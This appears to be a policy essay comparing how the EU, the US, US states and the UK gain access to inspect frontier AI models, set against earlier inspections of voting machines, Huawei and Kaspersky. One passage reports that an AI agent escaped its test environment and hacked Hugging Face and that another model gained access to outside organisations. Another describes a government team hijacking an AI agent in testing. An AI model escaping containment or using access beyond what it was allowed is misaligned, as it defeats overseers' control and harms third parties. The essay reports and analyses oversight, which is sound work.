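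An evaluation to check compliance would go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks the company for documents or information and decides that the answers are not enough.
2. It consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission requests access to the model, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
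5. The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, examine the model.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, which matter far more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, made clear that inspectors may ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is working. They could therefore record and alter activations. They may also ask for all the access the company's employees have, which would presumably let them train the model further.

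The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. Visitors to Kaspersky's transparency centres have no such protection. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can specify the connection speed. A developer that slows its outgoing traffic to protect its weights from theft may have to show that the inspectors can still do their work.

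When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The company under inspection can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. Huawei had more influence, since HCSEC's senior appointments needed its representatives' agreement.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If a company is growing quickly, the maximum is a smaller share of its current turnover, falling to 1 per cent if turnover has tripled since the previous year.

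The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. In an urgent case it can block a model before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Bowen, California's Secretary of State, needed less to act in 2007. She withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus because ES&S had obstructed the review.

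Companies have had to follow the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for models already on sale by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. But Article 92 doesn't require an evaluation before release, so the EU has no equivalent of the certification that a voting machine needs before an election.

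### Source code as a last resort

Different rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring, for judging creditwor­thiness and for controlling some medical devices. National authorities supervise most of these. They are entitled to all the documentation and to the data that the company used to train and test the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. They can read the source code only if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

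- They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have already tried tests and audits based on the company's data and documents, and these were exhausted or proved insufficient.

Article 74 does not mention weights either, and no later rule has added them, as one did for Article 92. An annex to the Act lets certification bodies examine a trained model's "relevant parameters" as a last resort, so the legislators could have included them in Article 74 too. An authority could argue that it cannot test a system properly without the weights, but a company could reply that the Act gives that access to certification bodies instead.

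The two conditions on access to source code may matter less than they seem to. An authority that suspects a hiring system of discriminating against women can get the training data without meeting either condition, and it could learn a lot from that data. The data might show that the company had taught the system to imitate biased decisions. The authority would probably learn less from the source code.

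The authorities will have to wait to use these powers fully. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the requirements apply, an authority can hardly claim to need source code to check compliance with them. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

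The same amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its owner's model. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain how the system works, or to keep records that the company might otherwise delete. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. A company that does not comply can face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

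Commission officials may enter only premises in the EU. They could visit Mistral's offices in Paris, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California. For those companies, the Commission would depend mainly on remote access and the threat of fines or exclusion from the European market.

### Requests for information, but no known evaluation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

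In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

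Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If that exemption applies to a model that breaks out of a test, the EU could not use its strongest inspection power to investigate some of the most worrying behaviour that developers have reported.

The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. In September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the Commission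 had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model by 1 June, two months before it could have compelled the company to provide it.

The Commission may be cautious partly because it lacks staff. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). HCSEC had about as many people to inspect one company's products.

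### The American executive order and the export ban

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Officials first use classified tests to measure a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A draft in May would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

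The order rules out any mandatory licensing or "preclearance", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In return for access, developers get safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has in practice created the licensing system that the order disclaims. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the framework as voluntary in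 form but with mandatory implications.

Export controls let the government stop a product from reaching foreigners but do not entitle it to examine the product. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to accept whatever access officials request. Voting-machine makers cooperated with California under a similar threat, though Bowen had to act under a published law and by a fixed deadline. Officials were supposed to design the American framework by 1 August, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government gets a model's weights or can only send requests to the model.

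### State laws that reach documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

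New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law sets up an inspection of the model itself. In 2007, by contrast, California could demand the source code of a voting machine and hire people to attack it. Under SB 53, the state can find out that a developer has no framework, or punish one that makes false statements. But if a developer honestly reports that it tested a model and found nothing dangerous, the state has no routine way to check whether the tests were any good, and its best source may be a whistleblower. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance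 well beyond the state.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would reveal much more if auditors had to rerun some of a company's safety tests than if they only had to check whether the company followed its own framework. A check of that kind would resemble Ernst & Young's audit at HCSEC, which examined budgets and procedures but not the quality of the inspectors' work.

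### What UK AISI and CAISI get by agreement

No British law requires developers to let UK AISI test their models. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works mainly through agreements with developers. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under an earlier name. These gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release.

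Companies have sometimes given the two institutes more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) said that UK AISI had received unreleased versions of the company's safeguards against biological misuse, along with models with some restrictions removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for danger, and they sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its models without safeguards. It also gave them the scores its safety filters assigned to each message, which showed how close an attack had come to succeeding.

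CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows that a government team can find a risk the vendor has dismissed. OpenAI's engineers had thought two flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and could take control about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, whereas Huawei took years to make some of its repairs.

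But all this access went to teams looking for ways around a product's safeguards, and companies have their own reasons to fix those weaknesses. The published accounts contain less about access to weights, training data or internal records, which an inspector would need to find out whether a developer had hidden something. The companies also decide how much access to give. If UK AISI published a damaging report, it could not compel the developer to supply its next model.

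### The four questions applied to AI

| Regime | Who chooses what is examined? | What may inspectors see? | Who learns the results? | What must follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | Weights, source code, the running model and its computers | Commission; Article 92 contains no duty to publish | Commission can order changes, impose fines or have the model withdrawn |
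| EU, high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | The authority; the AI Office must publish its decisions on violations | Corrections, fines or withdrawal |
| US executive order | Developer volunteers a model; NSA director decides if it is covered | Unknown; access lasts up to 30 days | Government, which may share results with developers | Nothing under the order, but officials can use export controls |
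| State laws | Legislature sets the topics | Documents; in Illinois, an annual audit from 2028 | Public and state officials | Penalties for breaking the law's duties |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Agreed with the developer | Often a model before release, sometimes without safeguards | Developer and government; some results are public | Nothing compulsory |

The EU's power over AI models most closely resembles California's power over voting systems in 2007. Officials in both cases choose which product to inspect, can demand its internals and can take it off the market. The EU can see more, since California's reviewers could not build some of the software themselves. But California had to review every voting system and published what it found, while the Commission can leave a model unexamined for years and keep an evaluation confidential. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems also resemble California's,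 although the authorities must try every other method before they read the code.

Like HCSEC, UK AISI has a team of specialists with a long-term relationship with the companies they examine. HCSEC's inspectors were Huawei's employees, but they had the source code in their own building. UK AISI's staff are not paid by the developers but rely on them to provide everything they test.

The American executive order formally lets the company decide whether to let officials in, much as a transparency centre does, but the threat of export controls makes the arrangement more like the negotiation with Huawei. The documents that states collect resemble Kaspersky's certificates, which can be useful but do not let anyone examine the product.

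### Amodei's plan and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a series of American laws. In June 2026 he said that Trump's order should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic published a framework at the same time, under which each developer would release a risk report at least every six months and engage an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would match developers with evaluators to stop companies from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

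Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the evaluator's main task would be to publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. That is a more modest job than HCSEC's. Such a reviewer could notice that a company had drawn the wrong conclusion from a test, but might miss a behaviour that nobody had tested for.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further that November. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, tests by outsiders, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

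Resident evaluators would address a weakness of every regime in the table. A team that gets a model for 30 days before release sees it only at that stage, after the developer may have been using it internally for months. A resident could watch the training, see which warnings the staff dismissed, and read incident records as they arrive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long they can stay at one plant, because people who work beside the same colleagues for years may come to see things their way. Resident evaluators at AI laboratories would need a similar limit.

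In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which could be very difficult before anyone had used the model. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In June, the company had argued that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules that were at least as strict.

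The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the government much more access. The Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a system without taking part in the testing program. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

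A different proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a serious gap in it, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have almost no effect if CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines. Bowen, by contrast, could withdraw ES&S's approval when the company submitted its code too late.

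*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for classifying audits. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Such a scale would help readers of an audit report judge how much a finding of no problems means, since that depends on how thoroughly the auditors could look. HCSEC would have ranked fairly high for access to source code but lower for resistance to deception, since it took years to discover that Huawei had been sending incomplete packages.

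### Capture, secrecy, cost and scarce experts

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected from the opposite political direction to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when it asked everyone to slow down.

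Anthropic could make two fair points in its defense, though they support inspection in general more than Anthropic's version of it. Its plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to want. Laws with a revenue threshold also spare the small competitors that regulatory capture usually harms. The leaked bill was weakest on who may act as an evaluator and when the government may stop a release, where a company's interests differ most from the public's. Congress could adopt the plan for outside testing and write those provisions itself.

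Developers fear that inspectors will leak weights or trade secrets, while the public may never learn what the inspectors found. The EU requires its experts to keep what they see confidential and to maintain security procedures, which protects developers but does little for the public. As a compromise, the Commission could publish summaries of its evaluations that are as detailed as the HCSEC Oversight Board's reports. The American framework is harder to defend on this point because even its rules are secret.

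The cost of inspection should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Even if an AI audit cost $5 million, about 19 times what California expected to spend on each voting system, it would be 1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that New York's law covers. The EU can recover the cost of its supervision from companies whose systems break the rules. Delay may hurt developers more than the expense, because a competitor could release several models while one company waited for approval. An evaluation that continues after release, as the EU's can, avoids the delay but exposes the public to the model before the evaluation is finished.

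The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. HCSEC could hire only a few of its many applicants. AI developers pay very high salaries for the skills that inspectors need, and strict independence rules shrink the pool further. For example, the Commission would have to count Apollo Research's work for AI companies against it, even though that work makes Apollo good at the job.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that a government team might inspect them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. A well-funded agency can handle five companies, and AI tools can do much of the reading. But the EU's 36 specialists also have to watch many smaller developers, and nobody yet knows how many specialists it would take to evaluate one model thoroughly.
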